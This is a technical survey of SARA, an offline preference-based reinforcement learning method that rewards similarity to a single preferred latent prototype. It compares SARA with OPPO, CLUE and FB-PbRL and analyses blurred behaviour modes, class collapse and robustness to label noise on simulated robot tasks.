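# Rewarding similarity to a single preferred latent: blurred behaviours, spurious features and exploitation outside the data

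## How similarity to preferred behaviour becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act by rewarding it. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) along with the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. On a real robot, trial and error costs money and breaks things, and it is hard to write a reward function that expresses what people want from the robot.

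Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy without trial and error, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour that may come from bad controllers as well as good ones. Preference-based reinforcement learning works out a reward function from people's choices between pairs of recordings. Methods that combine the two usually fit a reward model to these choices and then use it to train a policy. A few recent methods instead encode the preferred examples as a single vector and reward new behaviour for being close to it. SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment), which Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz introduced in June 2025 and have since revised, does this particularly directly.

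### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Walker2d, a standard task, simulates a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Seventeen numbers describe the robot's state (the height and tilt of its torso, its joint angles and its velocities), and an action consists of six torques, one for each thigh, leg and foot joint. SARA's preference labels for this robot come from *Preference Transformer* by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), who did the labelling themselves. They watched videos of two trajectory segments at a time. A trajectory segment is a short recorded sequence of states and actions, here 100 steps or three seconds long. Their instructions were to favour the segment in which the walker got further to the right while using little energy, but to mark a segment down if the walker was about to fall or moved abnormally, for instance by slipping or hopping on one leg, even if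 it covered more ground. Labellers who could not decide could give a neutral answer. Two segments and their label make up a preference pair.

Such a label carries little information. It covers a hundred steps at once, and it folds distance, energy, balance and gait into one choice. A learning algorithm needs a reward for every single step, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, applied to pairs of short clips. Write $r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these rewards over a segment $\sigma$. Then the chance that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

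$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}.$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, the model predicts an even split. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring segment a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points estimates the probability of a win. They also note that the sum does not discount over time, as if the labeller did not care whether a stumble came early or late in the clip.

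The reward $r$ is a neural network trained to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each segment and discarded pairs that the labeller called incomparable. In the offline setting, the trained network then assigns a reward to every step in the full set of recordings, most of which no person has judged, and an ordinary offline algorithm learns a policy from the recordings and these rewards.

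Researchers are dissatisfied with this two-stage method for different reasons. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, suspect that one number per step can't convey enough of what people care about in a complex task, and that a policy trained separately may exploit a miscalibrated reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, stress that labels are expensive and that a reward network trained on few of them overfits and generalises badly. SARA's developers were mainly worried about labelling mistakes, and report steadier results than Bradley-Terry methods when some labels are wrong.

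### SARA step by step

An encoder is a neural network that turns a segment into a vector, and that vector is the segment's latent. SARA's latents consist of 16 numbers. To measure how close two latents $a$ and $b$ are, SARA takes the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors drop out. The encoder learns from a contrastive loss, a training objective that is low when latents that belong together lie closer to each other than to latents that do not.

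SARA first splits the preference pairs, putting segments that won their comparisons into a preferred set and segments that lost into a non-preferred set. Neutral pairs have no winner, and SARA's developers leave them out in their analysis of labels for the hopper, a one-legged relative of the walker. After the split, the algorithm keeps no record of which segment beat which, so a clumsy walk counts as preferred if its rival fell over, and a good walk counts as non-preferred if its rival was slightly better. Because SARA doesn't need the pairing, it could in principle use a few recordings that a person likes and picks from a large pool without comparing anything, which its developers propose as future work.

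The labelled sets are small, with 500 pairs for the walker and hopper "medium-replay" datasets, which were recorded from an agent that was still learning, and 100 pairs for the other datasets. Each segment in a pair has 100 steps, so 500 pairs contain at most 100,000 labelled steps and 100 pairs at most 20,000.

Next, a first network, a transformer, encodes each segment separately. It uses attention, so the encoding of each step depends on the other steps in the same segment. Each step also includes a code for its position, so the encoding depends on the order of the steps. The network then averages its output over time to produce one vector $u_i$ for segment $i$.

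In each round of training, SARA then shuffles the preferred vectors and splits them into two random subsets, and does the same with the non-preferred ones. A second transformer takes in a whole subset at once and returns a single latent for it. Attention here runs between segments, so each segment's contribution depends on the others in its subset. SARA uses no position codes at this stage because the order of the segments is arbitrary. This gives four latents: $z_{p,1}$ and $z_{p,2}$ for the preferred subsets, and $z_{n,1}$ and $z_{n,2}$ for the non-preferred.

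The loss that acts on them is SimCLR, which comes from work on recognising images. For $z_{p,1}$ it reads

$$\ell(z_{p,1}) = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{p,2})/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{p,2})/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{n,1})/\tau} + e^{\cos(z_{p,1},\, z_{n,2})/\tau}},$$

with a matching term for each of the other three latents. The fraction is large when the two preferred subsets are close together compared with their distance from the non-preferred ones. The constant $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much a given gap in cosine counts, and SARA uses 0.1. Suppose $z_{p,1}$ has a cosine of 0.9 with its partner and 0.5 with both opponents. At a temperature of 0.1 the fraction is already 96% and the loss is close to zero. At a temperature of 1 the same arrangement would yield only 43%, and the loss would keep pushing hard.

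By design, no term in this loss refers to an individual segment. The number of subsets per class controls how many segments are pooled in each subset. More subsets means fewer segments in each, until every subset is a single segment. On the hopper replay data, average returns stayed between 84 and 85 with two, three or four subsets per class (100 on this scale is roughly expert performance). With sixteen, they fell to about 77, and the standard deviation rose from 3–4 points to 19. This is only one dataset, but the result fits the developers' explanation that pooling over many segments makes the method stable.

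After training, SARA stops splitting the preferred set and passes all of it through the encoder as one group. The resulting latent is the prototype $z^*$, a single vector that represents all preferred examples. A trained attention network does the pooling and can give some segments more influence than others, so $z^*$ is not an arithmetic mean of segment latents.

The non-preferred set yields a prototype $z_n^*$ in the same way, and the general form of the reward uses both:

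$$r_t = \alpha \cos(z_t, z^*) - \beta \cos(z_t, z_n^*).$$

In practice SARA's developers set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which leaves

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z^*).$$

This is the similarity reward in its simplest form, and they motivate it with a formula that relates cosine similarity to the probability of being preferred. On the hopper replay data, they tried three other weightings, including one that ignored $z^*$ and only rewarded distance from the non-preferred prototype. Average returns ranged from 83.9 to 84.7. The returns were likely this close because the two prototypes carry nearly the same information, though this is an inference from the loss. The SimCLR loss is lowest when the preferred subsets share one direction and the non-preferred subsets point in exactly the opposite direction. If training gets close to that arrangement, moving away from one prototype means moving towards the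 other, and all four weightings give the same reward on different scales.

The latent $z_t$ encodes the recorded trajectory up to and including step $t$, so the reward for a step depends on what came before it. The same torque in the same posture can earn a different reward after a smooth stride than after a stumble. The inputs also differ, since the prototype comes from a set of complete 100-step segments, while $z_t$ comes from one trajectory that may have only just begun. SARA's developers tried training the encoder on random pieces of 10 to 100 steps, which is closer to how the reward uses it. This slightly reduced the variation in returns on the hopper replay data and otherwise made little difference.

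Finally, SARA computes $r_t$ for every step in the full set of recordings and replaces any reward that came with the dataset. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a widely used offline algorithm, then learns a policy from the relabelled recordings without using the encoder.

For the walking robot, SARA turns a few hundred human choices into a direction in a 16-dimensional space, then uses that direction to give every recorded step a reward between −1 and 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model adjusts its per-step rewards until their sums account for the labels, whereas SARA trains its encoder to tell two groups apart and computes the per-step rewards from the geometry of the resulting space.

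### Three related designs

Other methods also steer an agent by one latent vector, but they obtain and use it differently than SARA does.

| Method | Human or expert input | Origin of the vector | Use of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | Segments sorted into preferred and non-preferred | Pooled: a trained encoder takes in the whole preferred set | Reward |
| OPPO | Preference pairs | Optimised: a free vector, fitted together with the encoder | Policy input |
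| CLUE | Expert recordings | Averaged: the mean of the expert latents | Reward |
| FB-PbRL | Preference pairs | Optimised: a search that minimises a preference loss | Policy input; also implies a linear reward |

OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization) is the method of Kang and colleagues, and it does without a separate reward. An encoder maps each trajectory to a latent $z$, and a policy that takes both the state and $z$ as input learns to reproduce the trajectory from which $z$ came. Given the latent of a limping walk, such a policy should limp. What remains is to find the latent of the walk that people would like best. OPPO treats this $z^*$ as a free vector and fits it with a triplet loss,

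$$\max\big(\lVert z^* - z^+ \rVert - \lVert z^* - z^- \rVert + m,\; 0\big),$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the latents of the winner and the loser of one preference pair. The loss reaches zero once $z^*$ is nearer to the winner by at least the margin $m$. Training alternates between this step, which also adjusts the encoder, and the reproduction of trajectories. At test time the policy simply receives $z^*$ as its input.

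Kang and colleagues base the loss on the assumption that people judge how closely each of two trajectories resembles an imagined ideal, and prefer the closer one. The vector $z^*$ stands for that ideal, so it need not be the latent of any recording. To test whether optimising $z^*$ helped, they ran the same policy with three different inputs on nine locomotion datasets. The scores totalled 718 with $z^*$, 582 with the latent of the best recording in each dataset, and 449 with that of the worst. The best recording's latent did slightly better than $z^*$ only on the walker's medium-expert data, which mixes mediocre and expert recordings. So a fitted vector can be more useful than any one example. However, these results concern $z^*$ as an instruction to a policy, and OPPO never uses the distance to $z^*$ as a reward for each step.

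CLUE (Calibrated Latent Guidance) does use distance as a reward. Liu, Zu and colleagues (2023), in *CLUE*, start from expert recordings, in some experiments a single one, where SARA and OPPO start from comparisons. Their encoder takes one state and action at a time, so the history that matters to SARA plays no role. It belongs to a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses an action, given the state, into a probability distribution over latents, and the other reconstructs the action from a latent drawn from that distribution. CLUE averages the latents of all expert steps into a vector $z_e$ and rewards a new step according to

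$$\hat r(s, a) = e^{-c\, \lVert z_e - z(s,a) \rVert^2},$$

where $c$ sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. It is 1 at the expert average and falls towards 0 further out.

The average expert latent represents expert behaviour well only if the expert latents lie close together. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training left them widely scattered and mixed with non-expert latents, so their mean did not represent expert behaviour and the reward was biased. They therefore add a loss term, $\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma \rVert^2$ averaged over the expert steps, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and the spread of each step's distribution. Minimising this term pulls all the expert latents to the origin, making them nearly identical, so the average describes them all. Removing the term generally lowered performance. SARA's loss has a similar but milder effect, since it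 brings together the latents of large random subsets, whereas CLUE brings together those of every expert step. Instead of a human expert, CLUE can use the successful runs in a dataset, or sort unlabelled recordings into clusters and treat each cluster as a separate expert with its own reward.

The most recent of these designs is FB-PbRL, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It builds on forward-backward representations, which an agent learns from recordings before it has any information about the task. A backward network turns each state and action into a vector $B(s,a)$. A forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards follows the policy that belongs to the vector $z$. The training makes the product of $F(s,a,z)$ and $B(s',a')$ approximate how often the agent will later find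 itself at $(s',a')$, with less weight on the distant future. Under suitable conditions, mainly that the components of $B$ are uncorrelated and equally scaled across the data, each $z$ then corresponds to the reward

$$r(s,a) = B(s,a) \cdot z,$$

and the best action for that reward is whichever one maximises $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. Choosing a vector amounts to choosing a reward and a policy at once.

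Human preferences enter in the choice of $z$. FB-PbRL represents a segment by the average of $B$ over its steps. Write $b^+$ for the average of the winner and $b^-$ for that of the loser. The method then looks for the $z$ that minimises, averaged over all preference pairs,

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot b^+}}{e^{z \cdot b^+} + e^{z \cdot b^-}}.$$

This has the shape of a SimCLR loss with a single opponent. It is also the Bradley-Terry model, because $z \cdot b^+$ is just the winner's average reward per step. As long as the two networks stay fixed, the loss is convex in $z$: it has no false valleys in which a search could get stuck, and $z$ has at most a few hundred components, so the problem is far easier than training a reward network. (The guarantee is for a $z$ that can range freely. FB-PbRL normally keeps its vectors at unit length, and the surface of a sphere is not a convex set, so it does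 not carry over automatically.)

Yang and colleagues saw that the vector found this way often lay far from the latents of the actual segments, so they added a second phase that adjusts both networks and $z^*$ together. With this phase, the problem is no longer convex, but the average return on four simulated walker tasks rose from 533 to 763 out of a possible 1,000, using 2,000 preference pairs labelled by a script.

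FB-PbRL shows that a reward measuring alignment with one fixed vector can be an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so SARA's use of such a vector does not in itself depart from the standard approach. SARA differs because it discards the record of which segments were compared with each other and never checks its per-step rewards against the labels. A smaller difference is that SARA uses only the angle between latents, so its reward cannot use a vector's length to represent a stronger form of the same behaviour.

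A similarity reward like SARA's may fail in two ways. First, people may approve of several distinct ways of behaving well, or modes, such as passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, and a single prototype vector may blur them into something that represents neither. The prototype may also absorb spurious features, which go with preference in the dataset but aren't a reason for it. Second, the dataset may have poor coverage of the states and actions that a policy would visit. Where coverage is poor, nobody has checked that a high cosine similarity to the prototype still goes with behaviour people would prefer, and the search for high reward may lead a policy to those states and actions. No known study has tested SARA directly for either failure.

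## What one vector can and cannot represent

SARA rewards a behaviour when its latent points in the same direction as a single vector. How well this can work depends on how far apart the preferred latents are, and a short calculation gives the exact relationship.

### The best single direction

Scale every preferred latent to length 1, which changes nothing for the cosine, and call the results $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Now look for the unit vector $v$ with the highest average cosine to them. Between unit vectors the cosine is simply the dot product, so the average is

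$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \cdot v = m \cdot v, \qquad m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i.$$

The product $m \cdot v$ equals $\lVert m \rVert$ times the cosine of the angle between $m$ and $v$, so it is largest when $v$ points the same way as $m$. The best single direction is therefore the normalised mean, $m / \lVert m \rVert$, and the average cosine it achieves is $\lVert m \rVert$, the length of the mean.

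SARA's attention-pooled $z^*$ need not equal the normalised mean, but its average cosine similarity to the preferred latents still cannot exceed $\lVert m \rVert$. This length is 1 if all the latents are identical, and it shrinks as they spread out.

Suppose people like two ways of passing an obstacle, on the left and on the right. The two are equally common in the preferred set, and their latents are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, at 90 degrees to each other. Their mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with length 0.71, so the best prototype points midway between them. Each mode scores 0.71, while a latent at the midpoint gets the highest score, 1, even though it may not appear in the preferred set. In general, two equally common modes at an angle $\theta$ each score $\cos(\theta/2)$, so the loss is negligible at 30 degrees (a score of 0.97) and large at 120 degrees (a score of 0.5).

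If four fifths of the preferred segments pass on the left and one fifth on the right, the mean is $(0.8, 0.2)$, only 14 degrees from the left mode. Passing on the left scores 0.97, passing on the right 0.24, and the midpoint 0.86. The midpoint no longer beats the common mode, but it easily beats the rare one. A latent 60 degrees from the left mode, on the side away from the right mode, also beats the rare mode with a score of 0.27, though it may be unrelated to anything people liked.

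If the two modes point in opposite directions and are equally common, their mean is the zero vector, which has no direction. Every unit vector then has an average cosine of zero to the set, so there is no best prototype. A network would still output some vector, but this average would not determine which one. Even a slight imbalance, such as 51 to 49, makes the direction of the more common mode the best one. That mode then scores 1, and the other scores −1, the lowest possible reward.

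### What the blending objection assumes

This arithmetic suggests an objection to single-prototype rewards, namely that they pay more for a bad compromise than for the good behaviours on either side of it. For the objection to hold, four things must be true:

- People approve of several distinct modes.
- The encoder gives these modes clearly different latents.
- A behaviour that blends the modes has a latent between theirs.
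- The blend is bad behaviour.

Any of them can fail. There may be only one mode, even where the recordings look varied. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) tried SARA on a simulated arm that reaches for targets. In the preferred recordings, the arm reached for targets in different places but always moved counterclockwise, which was the one thing that made those recordings good. With SARA's reward added to the ordinary task reward, the arm took the counterclockwise route to a small target that never appeared in the preferred recordings, although the clockwise route was shorter.

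The encoder may also map different modes to the same latent. If the latent captures the robot's speed and distance from the obstacle, but not the side on which it passes, then the same vector represents passing on the left and passing on the right.

The latent of a blended behaviour does not have to lie between the latents of the two modes it blends. A robot that steers midway between two good paths around an obstacle hits it and stops, which happens in neither mode, and a nonlinear encoder may map that segment far from both. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly the latents of deep image encoders react to changes in the input, and found no tight limit on how far a small change can move them.

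Some blends are harmless. If people like a walker at 1.0 and at 1.4 metres per second, they will hardly mind 1.2, even though the reward favours it for no good reason. Blending does damage when the blend falls outside the set of good behaviours, as it does when it leads into the obstacle.

### Class collapse

Of these assumptions, the one about separate latents has received the most study, though on images rather than robots. Supervised contrastive learning is contrastive training in which examples belong together if they share a label. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when all examples of a class share a single latent and the classes sit at the corners of a regular simplex, where every class is equally far from every other. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and two classes, such as preferred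 and non-preferred, lie at opposite points.

Merging a class into one point is called class collapse. The proof assumes classes of equal size, enough dimensions (SARA's 16 are more than enough for two classes) and an encoder that can map each example to any point. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same result for a related loss.

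Real networks come close to collapsing each class to a single point. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on photographs from 100 classes and measured how widely latents scatter within a class. With a purely supervised loss, the average variance within a class was 0.014. The variance of a set of unit vectors with mean $m$ is $1 - \lVert m \rVert^2$, so the mean of a typical class has a length of about 0.99, and one vector represents the class almost perfectly no matter what subtypes it contains.

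A purely self-supervised loss ignores the labels and only keeps each picture close to altered copies of itself. With this loss the variance was 0.83, which implies a length of about 0.41. An even mixture of the two losses gave a variance of 0.133 and a length of about 0.93. How much a prototype blurs thus depends largely on how the encoder was trained.

Researchers who work on images mostly regard collapse as a fault, because a collapsed encoder has lost distinctions that a later task may need. Lee and colleagues got the best average accuracy on eleven other datasets from the even mixture (69.1%, against 68.0% for the most collapsed encoder and 63.1% for the most scattered). The same loss of information helps a similarity reward. If segments that pass on the left and on the right share one latent, that latent is the prototype, and both modes score 1. Liu and colleagues deliberately produce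 this kind of collapse in CLUE by adding a loss term that pulls the expert latents together.

Collapse removes the problem for the modes in the data, but it leaves blends unconstrained. Only the latents of training examples enter the loss, and in the proof by Graf and colleagues these are free points that don't depend on any input. If some labelled segments show the robot driving into the obstacle, and those segments lose the comparison, training pushes their latents towards the opposite point and the blend scores close to −1.

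If no labelled segment shows a collision, the loss does not depend on where the encoder places collisions in latent space. If a linear encoder maps two inputs to the same latent, it also maps their midpoint to that latent. The blend would then score 1, the maximum, like the modes, and the reward would not discourage the policy from producing it. A deep network could map the midpoint to any latent.

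Using mixup to control where the latents of blends lie would do harm here. Mixup, a technique from image recognition, trains on mixtures of two inputs, with their labels mixed in the same proportion. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) derives where the resulting latents should lie. If the classifier has settled into the simplex arrangement, a mixture of two classes ends up at a combination of their directions that depends on the proportions. But two preferred segments have the same label, so their mixture would count as fully preferred, and the encoder would learn that steering down the middle is good.

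Collapse on the labelled segments may not occur on unlabelled recordings of the same modes, which make up most of what SARA has to score. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* for linear encoders and classes with hidden subclasses, such as fluffy and smooth-haired dogs. Every encoder that minimises the supervised loss merges the subclasses in the training data, but some keep them almost perfectly separable in new examples. The minimising encoder with the smallest weights merges them in new examples too.

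Xue and colleagues suspect that ordinary training favours the simpler, merging solution, and their experiment with a deep network fits this. They trained it on photographs with 20 broad labels and checked how well its latents distinguished 100 finer classes. The accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, as if the network first learned the subclasses and then unlearned them. If the same happens with trajectory segments, whether a prototype blurs two modes could depend on when training stops. (The paper also examines feature suppression, in which easy but irrelevant features crowd out those that matter.)

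Traces of the subclasses can survive for a long time. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) gave pairs of unrelated image classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, a common label and trained ordinary classifiers on them. The latents collapsed into five clusters, one per label, but each contained two smaller clusters, from which the researchers recovered the ten original classes with 93% accuracy. Such remnants hardly affect a similarity reward, since two equally common modes ten degrees apart would each score 0.996. However, they show that a nearly collapsed encoder can still retain the information about modes.

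### How far SARA's training goes

Graf and colleagues analysed a loss on single examples. SARA's loss acts on large random subsets, so it can be close to its minimum while the modes stay far apart.

Suppose half of 500 preferred segments lie at $(1, 0)$ and half at $(0, 1)$, and a plain average replaces SARA's second transformer. A random split into two subsets of 250 typically gives each subset about 131 segments from one mode and 119 from the other. The averages of the two subsets then point five or six degrees apart, a cosine of 0.995. If the non-preferred subsets are at least 90 degrees from them, the loss at SARA's temperature of 0.1 is practically zero, even though the modes are still 90 degrees apart and each scores only 0.71 against the overall average. Random subsets resemble one another because each contains about the same mixture, so the loss has almost no effect on the distance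 between the modes.

The actual attention network could still merge the modes or give one of them most of the weight, but this loss doesn't require it to. The loss would become an ordinary supervised loss, which is lowest under full collapse, only if each subset contained a single segment.

The only published picture of SARA's latents suggests that collapse is incomplete. Rajaram and colleagues mapped the labelled hopper segments in two dimensions, colouring them once by preference label and once by environment reward, the benchmark's built-in reward, which SARA does not use in training. Most preferred and non-preferred segments form separate groups, each with its prototype near the middle. But some segments that people preferred lie in a cluster far from $z^*$, and these have a low environment reward.

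Rajaram and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder resists poor labels. It also means that training did not bring all preferred segments to one point. The map does not distinguish modes because it does not colour segments by gait, and readers cannot infer cosines from it because t-SNE distorts distances. Sorting the preferred segments by gait and computing each group's average cosine to $z^*$ would answer the question directly.

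### Averaging over time

A segment can count as a blend without a single blended step in it. SARA's first transformer averages its outputs over time, and a toy model shows what this averaging does on its own. Let every step of passing on the left have the encoding $a = (1, 0)$ and every step of passing on the right $b = (0, 1)$, and let a segment's latent be the mean over its steps. A segment with 50 steps of each has the latent

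$$\frac{50a + 50b}{100} = (0.5,\, 0.5),$$

exactly the mean of a pure left segment and a pure right segment. With both modes equally common, the segment that switches scores 1 and the pure ones 0.71. The order of the steps makes no difference, so a robot that veers left and right at every other step, and gets past the obstacle on neither side, also scores 1.

SARA computes the reward at each step from the trajectory so far, so in this model switching sides increases the reward before the trajectory ends. After 50 steps on the left, a robot that stays there receives 0.71 per step, or about 35 over the next 50 steps. If it switches to the right, its reward per step rises from 0.71 to 1 as the average moves towards the prototype, for a total of about 46.

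The bonus comes from the normalisation inside the cosine. The plain dot product of $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the prototype is 0.71, the same as for either mode. But the averaged latent has length 0.71, and dividing by that length raises the score to 1. FB-PbRL's linear reward has no such bonus because it uses the unscaled average over steps. If a segment switches halfway, its reward is exactly the average of the rewards for the two pure segments. Scaling segment latents to unit length, which Yang and colleagues describe as the default, would bring the bonus back.

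SARA's encoder is richer than the toy model. Its attention and position codes allow a switch to affect the vector even after averaging. Whether it does depends on the labelled data. Registering switches lowers the loss if segments with switches regularly lose their comparisons, but makes no difference if the data contain no such segments.

### Prototype and separating direction

Instead of computing a prototype, one could fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same encoder's latents, with the reward $r(z) = w \cdot z$ for a latent $z$ of length 1. This reward also depends on a single direction, $w$, and also favours blends. If two modes at an angle $\theta$ have the same positive score $s$, the unit latent halfway between them scores $s / \cos(\theta/2)$, which is higher. This holds for any linear score on the unit sphere, whether the vector is averaged or fitted.

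The two methods set their direction differently, though. An averaged prototype points towards the preferred latents. Bradley-Terry training adjusts $w$ so that winners score higher than losers, and it depends only on the differences between their latents.

In the earlier example, four fifths of the preferred segments were on the left. If we add a bad behaviour that loses every comparison, with a latent 60 degrees from the left mode on the side away from the right mode, some directions now rank every pair correctly. When such directions exist, prolonged training turns a linear classifier towards the one with the widest margin, according to earlier work that Graf and colleagues cite. This applies to a linear Bradley-Terry model because it is a linear classifier of differences. In this example, the direction with the widest margin is 60 degrees from the left mode, towards the right one.

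| Behaviour | Angle of its latent | Score with the normalised mean | Score with the separating direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on the left (common) | 0° | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Passing on the right (rare) | 90° | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Blend of the two | 45° | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Bad behaviour | −60° | 0.27 | −0.50 |

The normalised mean scores the bad behaviour slightly above the rare good mode. The separating direction scores the bad behaviour far below both good modes, but it ranks the rare mode above the common one and the blend above either. The mean depends on how often each mode occurs, whereas the widest margin depends only on the comparisons that are hardest to rank correctly. Human labels usually contradict one another somewhere, so no direction ranks every pair correctly, and frequency then affects the Bradley-Terry model too. Subtracting the cosine to the non-preferred prototype, as SARA's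 general formula allows, would also rank the bad behaviour last in this example.

SARA's encoder learns to separate the two groups before the prototype is used, which makes the two methods more similar. If the groups collapse fully into two opposite points, every difference between a winner and a loser points along $z^*$, so both methods give the same direction. The methods differ more when the collapse is less complete.

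A separating direction also need not resemble any example, since it only has to tell segments apart. This may partly explain why FB-PbRL's fitted vector lay far from the segments' latents, a distance that Yang and colleagues attribute to task-agnostic pre-training.

Rajaram and colleagues made the closest experimental comparison. They trained an encoder contrastively on single segments and then fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to its latents. With a tenth of the labels flipped, SARA's average return was 84 against 65 for this alternative on the hopper replay data, and 78 against 66 on the walker replay data. On the walker's medium-expert data, both reached about 109. SARA's advantage on the replay data is large, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it is due to scoring by similarity, because the alternative lacks SARA's pooling over subsets as well as its prototype, and the published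 results cover only flipped labels.

### Blurred rewards and averaged actions

If a robot learns from recordings that pass on both sides and then drives into the obstacle, the reward may be innocent. The simplest way to learn from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions and uses no reward at all. Suppose that in front of the obstacle half the recordings steer left ($-1$) and half steer right ($+1$). A policy that outputs a single steering action $u$ and learns by minimising the squared error faces the loss

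$$\tfrac{1}{2}(u + 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(u - 1)^2 = u^2 + 1,$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$, straight ahead.

IQL, the algorithm that learns SARA's policies, can make the same mistake. It also imitates recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with a higher estimated value. If the policy is a bell curve around one action, as is common, the centre of the curve is a weighted average of the recorded actions. If a perfect reward were equal for both sides, the weights would be equal too, and the robot would still steer straight ahead. A prototype that scores one side at 0.97 and the other at 0.24 could prevent the crash, because the first side would get most of the weight, but the rare mode would then disappear from the policy.

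Scoring recorded collisions with the trained encoder would help tell the two faults apart. If collisions get a higher reward than clean passes, the reward is wrong. If they get a lower reward and the robot still collides, averaged actions are the more likely cause, and a policy whose action distribution can have two separate peaks should do better with the same reward.

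## Label noise, rare good behaviour and the use of several prototypes

SARA pools hundreds of preferred segments into one vector because people make labelling mistakes. A mislabelled segment usually resembles few of the other preferred segments, so pooling leaves it with little influence. Pooling also reduces the influence of good behaviours that are rare.

### Why SARA looks for consensus

A wrong label directly harms a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose segment 1 is better than segment 2, and let $\Delta$ be its current lead in total reward. Training on the correct label raises $\Delta$ with a strength of $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, while training on a flipped label lowers it with a strength of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Rajaram and colleagues note that the ratio of the second of these opposing gradients to the first, which works out to $e^{\Delta}$, grows without limit as the lead grows. At a lead of 3, the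 strengths are 0.05 for the correct label and 0.95 for the wrong one, so one mistake offsets about twenty correct labels.

This sounds worse than it is. A wrong label's strength never exceeds 1, and the ratio grows only because correct labels push less once the model agrees with them. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels on many similar pairs are wrong, the pushes balance at

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

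which is 2.2 for 10% errors, 1.4 for 20% and 0.4 for 40%. The lead shrinks, but the better segment stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. The greater danger is memorisation. With only 100 pairs, a large network can fit each wrong label separately by giving that particular segment a reward it doesn't deserve.

SARA's loss has no term for a single pair. A flipped label puts one bad segment in the preferred set and one good segment in the non-preferred set, where each is one among many. To see the effect in a simplified case, let all good segments have the latent $g$ and all bad ones $-g$, and let a plain average replace the attention network. With a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels flipped, the preferred set averages

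$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g - \varepsilon\, g = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g.$$

At 20% errors this is $0.6g$. The cosine ignores length, so the reward does not change. The reward reverses only when more than half the labels are wrong, which is also the limit for the Bradley-Terry model. If SARA tolerates errors better, this is probably because it is less prone to memorising individual labels.

SARA's developers think that attention further protects against label noise. They believe the first transformer gives little weight to the parts of a mislabelled segment that look like non-preferred behaviour, and the second combines the segments into a consensus. They support this with an ablation and a map of the latents, but offer no proof or measured attention weights.

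### Tests with flipped labels

Rajaram and colleagues randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the non-neutral labels in six datasets: two for the hopper, two for the walker and two for Franka Kitchen, in which a simulated arm handles objects in a kitchen. They trained each method with eight random seeds and compared SARA with three others. Preference Transformer is a Bradley-Terry reward model that takes the history of a segment into account. Its denoising variant drops up to 30% of the pairs at each training step, choosing those it fits worst. DPPO (direct preference-based policy optimization) uses a Bradley-Terry network to predict further preferences, then trains a policy on them without a reward. Averaging the published returns over the six datasets gives:

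| Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer with denoising | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

SARA's average barely changes when up to 20% of the labels are wrong, while Preference Transformer's falls by ten points. With the original labels, their averages are almost the same, so SARA's advantage appears mainly when errors are added.

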